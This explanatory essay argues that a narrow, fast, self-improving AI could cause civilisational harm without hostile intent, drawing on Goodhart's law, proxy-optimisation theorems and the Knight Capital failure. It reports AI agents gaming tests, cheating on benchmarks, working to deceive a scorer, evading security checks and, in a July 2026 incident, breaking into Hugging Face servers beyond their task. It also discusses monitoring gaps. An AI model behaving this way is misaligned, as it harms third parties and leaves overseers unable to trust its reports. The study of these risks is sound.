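# How a fast, self-improving narrow AI system could threaten civilisation without hostile intent

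## What the argument claims and where it comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue targets that people set for them, and AI safety researchers study, among other things, what happens when such a target is slightly wrong. One argument holds that a system could endanger a whole civilisation without being generally intelligent or bearing any ill will towards people. It would have to be very good at one task, such as trading shares or designing proteins, perform it on a very large scale and faster than people can respond, and keep getting better at it. The damage would be a by-product of the system's success at its task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is a recent statement of the general idea that catastrophe requires neither consciousness nor hostility, and that a narrow capability can have large consequences when it works through a powerful interface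 or influences a critical decision.

Written out, the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. The system optimises a proxy, meaning a measurable target that stands in for what its owners want and that differs from it somewhere.
2. It acts faster than people can notice a harm, decide what to do and make the correction take effect.
3. It runs at a scale, across many copies or many decisions, at which its errors add up instead of cancelling out.
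4. It improves itself within its domain, so that its output raises its own later performance.
5. People have connected it to systems on which civilisation depends, such as financial markets, the public's sources of information, or laboratories that work with living organisms.

Conclusion: the system could do damage on the scale of a civilisation, although harm to people is no part of what it aims at.

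A competent system does harm because its target is flawed. Nobody stops it in time because it is fast, and the harm does not average out because it operates at scale. Self-improvement makes these problems worse, because a system that gets better at pursuing its proxy pushes further into cases where the proxy differs from what its owners want. The argument needs this premise least, since a system with fixed abilities can already be badly aimed, fast and widely deployed. Very little of the argument remains if the system is not connected to something people depend on.

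Someone can accept all five premises without accepting the conclusion. Together, the premises make it plausible that a large harm could arrive quickly in an important place. For that harm to threaten civilisation, people would also have to be unable to repair the damage, and none of the premises establishes this. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that global disruption does not imply the collapse of civilisation, that collapse does not imply extinction, and that each step needs its own evidence.

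### Three definitions

A narrow system is an AI system whose strong abilities lie in one domain.

Hostile intent means that a system aims at harm to people, either as an end or as a chosen means. Under this definition, a system that cuts the power to a control room so that nobody can switch the system off has hostile intent, even if it bears nobody any malice. Hostile intent is absent when a system overloads the power grid because its target takes no account of the grid's limits. The argument also leaves out people who use AI as a weapon. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) sorts the causes of AI catastrophe into intentional, structural, accidental and internal ones. Only the intentional kind, malicious use, falls wholly outside the argument. A flawed target is an internal cause, careless deployment is an accidental one, and competition that rewards speed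 over caution is a structural one.

A civilisational threat is a danger of global harm so severe that recovery would take generations or never come. This is the hardest of the terms to define, and researchers on global catastrophic risk (the study of disasters that do serious damage worldwide) have not agreed on a threshold. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, concede that their title "lacks a sharp definition". They exclude a disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars, include one that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars, and deliberately leave the range between vague. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, restated the upper figures as the definition, without the vague range between. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a threshold of several million deaths or severe disruption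 of the global social and political order, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets the threshold at harm affecting roughly a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. Sienicki and Sienicki propose no number. They define collapse as a large and persistent decline in the capacities that sustain global civilisation, and they require an assessor to say which functions have failed and what would count as restoring them.

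Existential risk, the risk of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential, is more serious than all of these. Its definition is also contested, and Greaves surveys a range of rival definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Such a catastrophe need not be a single event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones.

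How hard the argument is to make depends heavily on the threshold. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million people, which makes it a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Cirkovic's figures, but civilisation did not need generations to recover from it. A market crash that destroyed 10 trillion dollars would also count as a global catastrophe. Showing that a trading system could cause such a crash would be serious, but it would not establish a civilisational threat, which depends on how long recovery takes rather than on the size of the initial loss. That standard is stricter than global catastrophe and looser than existential risk, which allows no recovery.

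### Narrow ability and narrow objective

A system can be "narrow" in its abilities or in the objective people give it. A chess engine is narrow in both. A general language model instructed to raise an investment fund's quarterly returns has broad abilities but a narrow objective, a single measurable target. Most of the powerful systems of 2026 are, like this one, general models that users can set to narrow tasks.

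The difference between narrow abilities and a narrow objective affects what counts as evidence. A system with narrow abilities does not understand its operators and cannot talk them out of switching it off, so it escapes correction only if it is quick or if nobody grasps what it is doing. A general model with a narrow objective might also escape in other ways, such as deceiving the people who supervise it. Harm done by a general model pursuing a simple target therefore bears on the claim about flawed targets, but it is weak evidence that narrow ability is enough to create the danger. Restating the argument in terms of narrow objectives would make it cover far more of the systems now in use, but it would give up the argument's most distinctive claim, that the danger does not depend on general intelligence.

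### From Wiener to the present

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), made most of the argument in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the assumption that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put into it, so people can always step in and change its course. He accepted that we may well be unable to build a machine whose behaviour we could never come to understand. But he argued that machines work far faster than people over a limited range of tasks, so they can outdo us at a task without exceeding our intelligence. We may understand what a machine has done only long after it has finished, when our criticism has no effect.

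Wiener's working example was the checkers programs of his day. They used records of earlier games to adjust the weight they gave to different features of a position, and after ten to twenty hours of play they could beat the person who had programmed them. Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, published a rebuttal the same year. Wiener used a medical analogy to explain how control could fail. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and still be unable to stand, because the nerves do not carry signals about the position of the limbs. Similarly, a machine's owner may have a working switch but lack the information he needs to know that he should use it.

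Speed in this argument is always relative to how quickly someone can respond. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, the apprentice sets a broom to carrying water and cannot stop it. Wiener remarked that if the apprentice had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. In another example, a factory owner programs his bottle factory for maximum productivity. By the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, the stock of unsaleable bottles may have bankrupted him. The factory is not fast by the standards of computers, or even of factories, but it makes too many bottles before its owner learns that he should stop it.

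Wiener's most alarming case concerned war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so its programmers would have to use a war game. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. The flaw is the same as in the bottle factory, but the stakes are higher because people have connected this machine to an arsenal instead of a warehouse. Wiener's version leaves out scale, since his machines work one at a time and he does not consider thousands of copies with the same defect. He also combined this argument with a broader one, warning in the same paper that more capable machines brought closer the dominance over mankind that Samuel Butler had foreseen in the nineteenth century.

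A popular version of the argument from the early 2010s, Gizmodo's *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?*, separated narrow AI from runaway self-improvement, which it expected only from the general systems that would come later. It dealt with "weak" AI, systems that match or beat people in one area only, and attributed the danger less to their power than to the speed of the damage, increasingly interconnected infrastructure and badly stated goals. One of its cases shows why copying matters. In 1988 Robert Morris, a student at Cornell, released a program meant to measure the size of the internet. The program copied itself through known weaknesses in common software and disrupted thousands of computers for days, much as an attack would. The article expected disasters from narrow AI to be containable, though only just.

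The best-known line on the subject comes from Stephen Hawking, who wrote in a Reddit question-and-answer session that the real risk with AI "isn't malice but competence" (reprinted in Tegmark, 2015, *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*). He compared humanity to ants in a valley that the manager of a hydroelectric project is about to flood. The manager does not hate the ants, and drowning them serves no purpose of his, so he has no hostile intent by the definition above. But Hawking was writing about a superintelligent AI. The ants drown because the engineers are far more capable than they are, and more time to respond would not have saved them. The teacher whose question he was answering came closer to the present argument by describing software that has no motives and ruthlessly optimises a function that people wrote. Hawking's remark supports the claim that catastrophe does not need malice, but it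 is not evidence that narrow competence would be enough to cause one.

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, treated narrow AI as a separate category. They sorted possible catastrophes by the power of the system and by whose agency causes the disaster, and argued that different dangers dominate at each level of power. They counted only human extinction and the end of civilisation as catastrophes. A narrow system, they wrote, may have superhuman performance in its domain, and could be extremely dangerous if people can come to harm in that domain. A computer virus with narrow AI becomes a global risk if the hardware it infects exists all over the world or can act worldwide, a condition close to the argument's premises about scale and connection. They added that methods for controlling a superintelligence would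 probably not work on narrow systems.

Turchin and Denkenberger's scenarios support the argument less than their classification suggests. Many require a person who wants to do harm: a state that writes a virus as a weapon, a biohacker who uses narrow AI to work out dangerous genomes, or terrorists with tiny robots. They judged that a virus that hit only one of the domains they list would not cause an extinction-level catastrophe. They thought that would take many viruses at once, or one that could reach almost every computer, and in either case deliberate programming for maximum damage. Other scenarios require no malice, including accidents in critical infrastructure and a planning system for nuclear deterrence that picks a ruinous way to "win", as in Wiener's war game.

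They also held that narrow AI cannot improve itself. This claim rests largely on their scheme, in which self-improvement is the step from narrow AI to the next level, so it contradicts one of the five premises less directly than it appears to. A few pages later they describe ransomware (software that locks people's files and demands payment) that uses its income to hire people to add to its capabilities, and they call it "self-improving". If self-improvement means any loop in which a system's output raises its own later performance, their ransomware qualifies, even though the loop includes human programmers. Whether real narrow systems can keep such a loop running for long is an empirical question.

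Later academic work has mostly defended a weaker conclusion. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, treat existing and near-term AI as something that makes other disasters more likely or harder to handle, much as a war between great powers raises the chance of nuclear weapons use. They trace these effects through the balance of power between states, companies and citizens, and through the security of information. They build on *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, in which Liu and colleagues argue that existential outcomes may result from interactions between vulnerabilities that look unremarkable individually. The weaker conclusion is easier to believe than the claim that a single system brings down a civilisation, but evidence for it does not automatically support that claim.

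### The contrast with power-seeking

People who speak of catastrophic risk from AI usually have another argument in mind, which Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini call the Problem of Power-Seeking in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical literature. It concerns advanced systems that act as agents with goals. Whatever its final goal, such a system will pursue it more effectively if it stays in operation, acquires resources and improves itself, so it has a reason to do these things. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so nobody can rely on a highly intelligent system to have decent aims. The system may gain power through abilities far beyond ours, through many copies that cooperate, or because people hand power over. It then comes into conflict with people over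 resources and control. Many who make the argument add the singularity hypothesis, that human-level AI would soon lead to vastly more capable systems. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds the premise that some systems will know what they are and whether they are in training or in use, and takes the end point to be permanent human disempowerment.

The argument about fast narrow systems does without nearly all the assumptions of the argument about power-seeking AI. The system need not have plans of its own, be aware, resist being switched off or have any ability beyond one domain. The argument still assumes that targets can be misstated and that the system can improve itself, though only within its domain. It also makes the system's speed relative to human response a separate premise. Copies of the system matter in both arguments, but they would have to cooperate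 to seize power, while a shared defect is enough for them to do harm by accident. A narrow system also does not have to win access to the things people depend on, as a power-seeking system would, because the people who install it provide that access.

Several standard objections therefore do not apply to the narrow argument. Bales and colleagues report doubts about whether the supposedly convergent subgoals are useful for most goals, whether a truly intelligent system would keep a foolish goal, and whether advanced AI needs goals at all. A trading program with a badly chosen target can lose a great deal of money whether or not these doubts are justified.

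But the narrow argument also loses one explanation for lasting harm. A system that seeks power has a reason to keep people from stopping it, so the harm might continue after they notice it and might become permanent. A narrow system doesn't resist, so its operators can stop it once they understand what is happening and have a working way to do so. Its direct harm therefore depends on how fast it does damage and how long they take to respond. Harm can outlast the shutdown only if the system's effects continue without it, as when bank failures cause other banks to fail or a pathogen it designed keeps spreading.

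## How harm arises without hostile intent

The owners of a system can rarely measure everything they want from it, so they score it on a proxy that covers only part of it. While the system is weak, this gap does little harm, because the changes that raise the score tend to help the owners too. A stronger system runs out of such changes and starts to raise its score by using money, time or attention needed for the things the score leaves out. The owners then lose those things. The system does not aim to cause this loss, but the loss does not lower its score.

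### Goodhart's law

Economists described the problem before AI researchers did. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019) applies this remark to AI systems. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated Goodhart's remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. People now usually state it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

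David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone gets some who play badly. In extremal Goodhart, the correlation holds in the cases people have seen, but optimisation pushes beyond them. More fertiliser helps crops grow until the dose burns their roots. In causal Goodhart, the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, for instance, so a language model that learns from people's ratings may write longer answers that are no better. In adversarial Goodhart, someone or something manipulates the proxy. A system that tampers with its own score is adversarial in this sense even if it is indifferent to people's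 welfare. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left this mechanism out of its results because the models of the time were too weak to manipulate the proxy, but warned that later models might be able to.

The amount of harm depends on the errors in the proxy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a very simple case, M = G + ξ, where M is the measured score, G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. Suppose someone picks the highest-scoring of many options. If G and ξ are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, then on average half of the score's excess over the mean reflects the true goal, so an option that scores 6 points above the mean is about 3 points better than the mean. The chosen option is worse than its score suggests, but stronger selection still improves the true goal on average.

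The result changes if the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Options then reach the top of the ranking mainly because of huge errors. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, the correlation between M and G turns negative among the top scores, and selecting harder gives people less of what they wanted. Optimising a flawed target is therefore sometimes only wasteful and sometimes harmful, and the owners may not know in advance which it will be.

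### The cost of what the target leaves out

A proxy can also measure some things perfectly and omit others. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the effects of such an omission. A person cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility U rises with each of them. A constraint limits their combined levels, so at the limit she can have more of one attribute only by giving up some of another. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall. She gives a robot a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, and the robot raises the proxy step by step as far as it can.

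Their first theorem is that if a robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. This is because if a missing attribute were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and get a higher score, so it would not have settled.

Suppose a power company has 100 crew-hours a week to divide between connecting new customers (x hours) and maintaining old lines (y hours), so x + y = 100. Each extra hour on either job is worth less than the one before, and the company's true value is V = √x + √y. The company scores its scheduling system on connections alone, so the system's score is P = √x. The crews start with 20 hours of connections and 80 of maintenance.

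| Connections (x) | Maintenance (y) | Score P = √x | True value V = √x + √y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.47 | 13.42 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.94 | 13.42 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Moving the first 30 hours helps the company, because the crews had been connecting too few customers. After that, the score keeps rising while the value falls. By the time the system has moved 60 hours, the value is back to its starting level, although the score has doubled. Moving the very last hour adds 0.05 to the score and removes maintenance worth 1.00. A manager who judged the system on its first few weeks would have correctly concluded that it was helping the company.

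The amount of harm depends heavily on the floor. If a regulator required at least 25 hours of maintenance, the system would stop at 75 and 25 hours, where V is 13.66, slightly better than at the start. The harm also depends on how badly people need the missing good. In the example, the company loses at most about a quarter of its starting value. If V were ln x + ln y instead, it would fall without limit as maintenance approached zero. The harm from a flawed target can be minor or disastrous depending on what the target omits, so the mechanism alone does not show that the harm would be large.

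Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which a robot optimising an incomplete proxy causes unlimited loss. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. At least one attribute left out of the proxy must also be able to fall low enough. Then, whichever attributes the person includes in the proxy, the robot eventually drives her utility below any given level. The first condition is also necessary, because without it the guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy. It typically holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a recommender system whose designers value four things but score it on only two. Overall utility rises at first, levels off and then drops, and the eventual loss occurs whichever two the designers choose.

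These theorems describe a limiting case in which the proxy never changes and the robot optimises it completely, and they give no time scale for the damage. In practice, owners revise their targets and systems stop well short of the best possible score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that relaxing the assumptions removes the guarantee of loss. A robot that leaves untouched every attribute missing from the proxy does no harm of this kind, but such a robot is hard to build because the list of those attributes is long and partly unknown.

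Alternatively, the person can keep revising the proxy so that it always contains the attributes she currently values most relative to the resources they require. This guarantees improvement as long as the robot does not needlessly destroy resources, leaves her free to revise the proxy, and changes the world slowly relative to her reaction time. In the power company example, if the system moves one hour a week and the manager reviews the split every month, it overshoots the best split by at most about four hours, which barely lowers V. If a system with the same flawed target moves all 80 hours before the first review, V goes straight to 10.

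### Specification gaming in current models

The scheduling system neglects maintenance, but it does connect customers. A system can also raise its score without doing the work, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if it scores highly on the evaluation but the developers or users did not intend it. In these cases the target omits how the owners wanted the work done.

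The researchers built eight settings, five of them outside programming. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In another, a customer-service assistant can protect its rating by sending the feedback link to friendly customers but not angry ones. Every model they tested gamed the target at least some of the time in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of models, before and after reinforcement learning (training by reward) to strengthen step-by-step reasoning. In every pair, the trained model gamed the target more often, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. This fits the account above, in which optimising a score harder widens the gap between the score and what people wanted. However, the researchers could not tell whether the trained models reasoned more about how to game the tasks or only wrote more of that reasoning down.

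METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had reported similar behaviour in OpenAI's o3 model a year earlier. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, METR found gaming in 39 of 128 runs (30.4%). On one task o3 gamed all 21 runs, typically by computing the answer in advance and storing it so that a program would appear to run fast. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on another METR task set, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. A small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, found gaming in all 10 runs. Clarifying the instructions made no difference, but an instruction with more detail about the situation reduced gaming to 3 of 10 runs.

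More recent cheating rates vary widely. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI agents (models that act through software tools) difficult assignments in ten categories and planted an opportunity to cheat in most of them. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tested mostly older models on different tasks, reports rates from 0% to 13.9%.

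These numbers depend on the test as well as the model. When Phan and colleagues replaced the software that connected the model Muse Spark 1.3 to its tools, its average rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) concludes that a model's rate in one setting does not predict its rate in another. There is therefore no single figure for how often current systems game their targets, but several research groups have found that many do so when they have the chance.

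It is less certain whether the problem is getting worse. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that cheating rates generally rose with successive model releases on five sets of agent tasks, but it treats the trend as descriptive because the tasks offered different opportunities to cheat. Phan and colleagues found that, on matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than three newer agents, even after finding a planted clue.

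Gaming also distorts the measurements people use to judge how dangerous a model is. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. R&D World reported that OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its documentation for the model.

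These are all general models with a narrow objective, so their behaviour is relevant only to the premise about flawed targets. Most of the gaming was also harmless in itself, usually resulting in an undeserved test score.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents gaming a test did real damage outside it. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a given weakness to break into a practice program and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some tasks were impossible because the weakness did not allow a break-in. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack the real servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026)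 covers the reports that OpenAI and outside investigators published on 26 August.

The outside investigators were two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that within hours the agents had a general method for producing flags without solving their tasks. But they had inferred from a paper about the benchmark that the scorer would also check how they got each flag. They spent days on ways to deceive this check, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work. METR understands that OpenAI had never switched the check on, so the agents could have handed in their flags and passed.

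METR inferred the agents' motives from their written reasoning. An AI system analysed the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its peak hour. It could assign several motives to one agent, and it found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. It classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to separate. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. Greenblatt's (2026) summary also gives learning how the scorer worked as the most common reason, but he was one of the investigators, so it is not an independent source. The exact percentages are uncertain, but it is better established that the recorded reasons concerned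 scores, shared resources and help for other agents, and did not include a wish to injure Hugging Face.

This makes the incident a hard case for the definition of hostile intent, which covers harm chosen as a means as well as an end. Exposing a company's private data did nothing for the agents' scores, so that harm was not a means to their goal. But the break-in was deliberate, and many agents wrote that it lay outside their task. One of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If unauthorised access counts as a harm to the people who own the machines, then the agents chose a harm as a means, and the incident falls outside the argument. On a narrower view of harm, the incident is an example of an innocuous goal, passing a test, leading to damage that nobody wanted.

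Either way, harm arises differently here than in the power company. The scheduling system there makes no plan and breaks no rule, whereas the agents divided up work, argued about ethics and tried to get round security checks. The incident shows that general models can carry out a serious intrusion without malice.

### Whose intentions?

Arthur Samuel would have objected to any talk of an AI system's motives. Wiener had credited the newest machines with "a certain degree of thinking and communication" (Hong, 2004, *Man and Machine in the 1960s*). Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, malfunctions aside, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. He argued that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary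 ones that follow from these by the programmer's rules.

Samuel's claim that a machine has no will agrees with the main point here, that a system can do great harm without wanting to. His wording also leaves out the difference between what a programmer intends and what the programmer specifies. The power company's managers intended reliable supply and new connections, but specified only new connections. The trouble arose because the system did exactly what they specified.

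If domination requires a will, Samuel's objection does weaken Wiener's broader warning that machines might come to dominate people. But Samuel also claimed that a machine does nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed, which is less true of modern systems, because developers specify a reward and let training find the procedure. The agents set up a message board, for example, without anyone at OpenAI telling them to.

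Identifying who is responsible for an AI system's actions may not make anyone safer, since a power cut does the same harm whether the fault lies with the scheduling system or with the manager who configured it. Still, if the intentions belong to people, perhaps the blame does too. On this view, whoever chose a bad target and connected the system to something important is responsible for the result, and talk of dangerous AI only distracts from that. Phan and colleagues remark that agents have carried out several operations that prosecutors would charge as felonies if a person had done them, so who answers for such acts is a practical question.

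Holding people responsible for harm reduces danger only by changing what they do beforehand. A company that expects to pay for a blackout has a reason to score its system on maintenance. That incentive weakens when nobody can trace the harm to a particular system, or when the loss is far larger than the company could pay, as it would be if the harm threatened civilisation.

### Whether a clever system would know better

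Some critics also argue that a system capable of enormous harm would be too intelligent to cause it by mistake. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replies to several versions of this objection. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks that fears of AI project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who sees no reason for AI systems to have an instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Both object to the idea that machines would want power, which the narrow argument does not assume.

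In a passage that Russell quotes, the roboticist Rodney Brooks denies that a program could be clever enough to invent ways of subverting human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing people. But a narrow system can be skilled in its domain without knowing what people want. The scheduling system could become the best scheduler in the world while knowing only about crew-hours and connections. Russell makes a similar point about self-driving cars, which do not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as they become better drivers.

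Brooks may still be right about elaborate schemes, since a system with no model of people could hardly plan to manipulate a government or talk its way past a guard. If he is, a narrow system could cause harm only directly, through ordinary outputs such as schedules, trades or molecules. The argument still holds, but it depends more on the premise about connection, because those outputs can do damage only where people let them take effect.

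The objection has more force for a general model, which does have a picture of what people want. Russell replies that a machine may be well aware of a problem for humans and still not treat it as a problem, because its objective gives it no weight. Recent evidence supports him. In one *CheatBench* task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its ability. After seven failed designs, it located a colleague's submission, wrote that it should not look at or copy the work, and opened the file in its next action. Phan and colleagues also found that agents cheated no less in runs where they said they suspected someone was testing their honesty. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often recorded that the attack was out of scope, but rarely stopped because of it.

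Understanding human wishes still helps, because a model that grasps what "do your own work" means can respond to the instruction. Phan and colleagues found that explicit reminders often reduced cheating substantially, although one model cheated more after being told to submit its own work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of their ten categories, but it cheated in 62% of the mathematics runs. Some agents in the July incident also held back. One asked the others whether it should email a real researcher for access to data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first seems to have dropped the plan. Developers can therefore use a system's knowledge of human wishes to influence its behaviour, though that knowledge does not guarantee good behaviour. Developers of narrow systems lack this option, because a scheduling program cannot understand a reminder of what the company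 meant.

### What monitoring looks for

People monitoring AI systems for danger often look, with good reason, for signs of bad intentions, such as plans to deceive, concealed actions or attempts to gain power. METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was overt and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents of concealment, because more serious tendencies would probably show up too. It added that a future model that visibly misbehaved much less might be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection.

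Such monitoring can miss harm that has no bad intention behind it. When the investigators of the Hugging Face incident searched the transcripts for attempts to deceive humans, they found only rare and weak examples, even though hundreds of agents were carrying out an attack. They found much more when they searched for other things, including frequent reasoning about how to get past automated security checks. A monitor that looked for actions outside the assigned task would have found far more to report than one that looked for hatred of Hugging Face or plots against OpenAI's staff.

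The scheduling system would pass both kinds of inspection. It hides nothing, stays within its permissions and does what its owners told it to do. Between the second and third rows of the table, its score rises by 26% while the company's true value falls by 5%, and a manager who watches only the score sees only the improvement. To catch the problem, he has to measure maintenance separately and keep that measurement out of the score, so that the system can't raise its score by distorting it. He can do this only for things he has thought to measure. He will discover other damage only when its effects appear, which can take time, just as old power lines can keep working for some time after repairs stop.

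## When damage outruns the human response

A manager who discovers damage late still has to decide what to do about it and make the correction take effect. If noticing takes N minutes, deciding D minutes and acting A minutes, his response time is T = N + D + A. If the system does harm at a rate r(t), where t is the time since it went wrong, the harm it does before he stops it is that rate summed over the response time:

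H = ∫₀ᵀ r(t) dt

At a constant rate r, the total harm over a response time T is rT, so halving the response time halves the harm. If the rate grows, as it might when a fault spreads to more machines or each error sets off others, halving the response time cuts the harm by more than half. Suppose the rate doubles every 5 minutes. After 20 minutes it is 16 times its starting value, and after 45 minutes it is 512 times. In the table, one unit is the harm done in one minute at the starting rate.

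| Minutes before the stop | Total harm, constant rate | Rate at the stop, doubling | Total harm, doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 20 | 20 | 16 | 108 |
| 45 | 45 | 512 | 3,686 |

Stopping after 20 minutes instead of 45 avoids 56% of the harm if the rate is constant, and 97% if the rate doubles every five minutes. In the doubling case, about half of the harm occurs in the last five minutes. Only 3% has occurred after 20 minutes, so someone looking at the losses then may reasonably think there is time to investigate. This calculation applies only to the early phase, because the fault eventually runs out of money or machines and the doubling stops.

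Wiener illustrated the problem with a driver who hits a wall before he can react and stop the car. The driver knows what to do, but people in charge of a complicated system often have to work out what is wrong first, which can take far longer than reacting.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 a fault caused its software to buy and sell shares for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million on the resulting positions. The software contained no AI and optimised no target, and nobody meant any harm. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

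The fault was in a router, a program that received customers' orders from Knight's other systems and split each one into smaller orders for the exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to stop sending small orders once they added up to the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

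In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the order setting, or flag, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check his work.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders without limit. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 trades a second. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than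 10%.

Staff could have caught the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 an internal system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Senior staff saw large positions building up in an internal account when the market opened, but could not find the cause. The account mixed positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic warnings, did not display the limits it was supposed to help them enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff did not use the e-mails that named the fault in their diagnosis.

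Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology team tried to repair the router while it was still trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers on which it was working. Orders reaching those servers then switched on Power Peg there too, so the attempted fix made the harm grow faster. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders without anyone having to understand them, and the SEC concluded that staff had needed clear guidance on when to do this.

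The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The settlement resolved the first case the SEC had brought under its market access rule (SEC, 2013). In its order, the SEC wrote that the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The case is good evidence for the premise about response time. It also suggests that human reaction time is a poor guide to how quickly an organisation responds, since a person can press a button in a second but Knight took 45 minutes to respond.

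### Events that end before anyone can react

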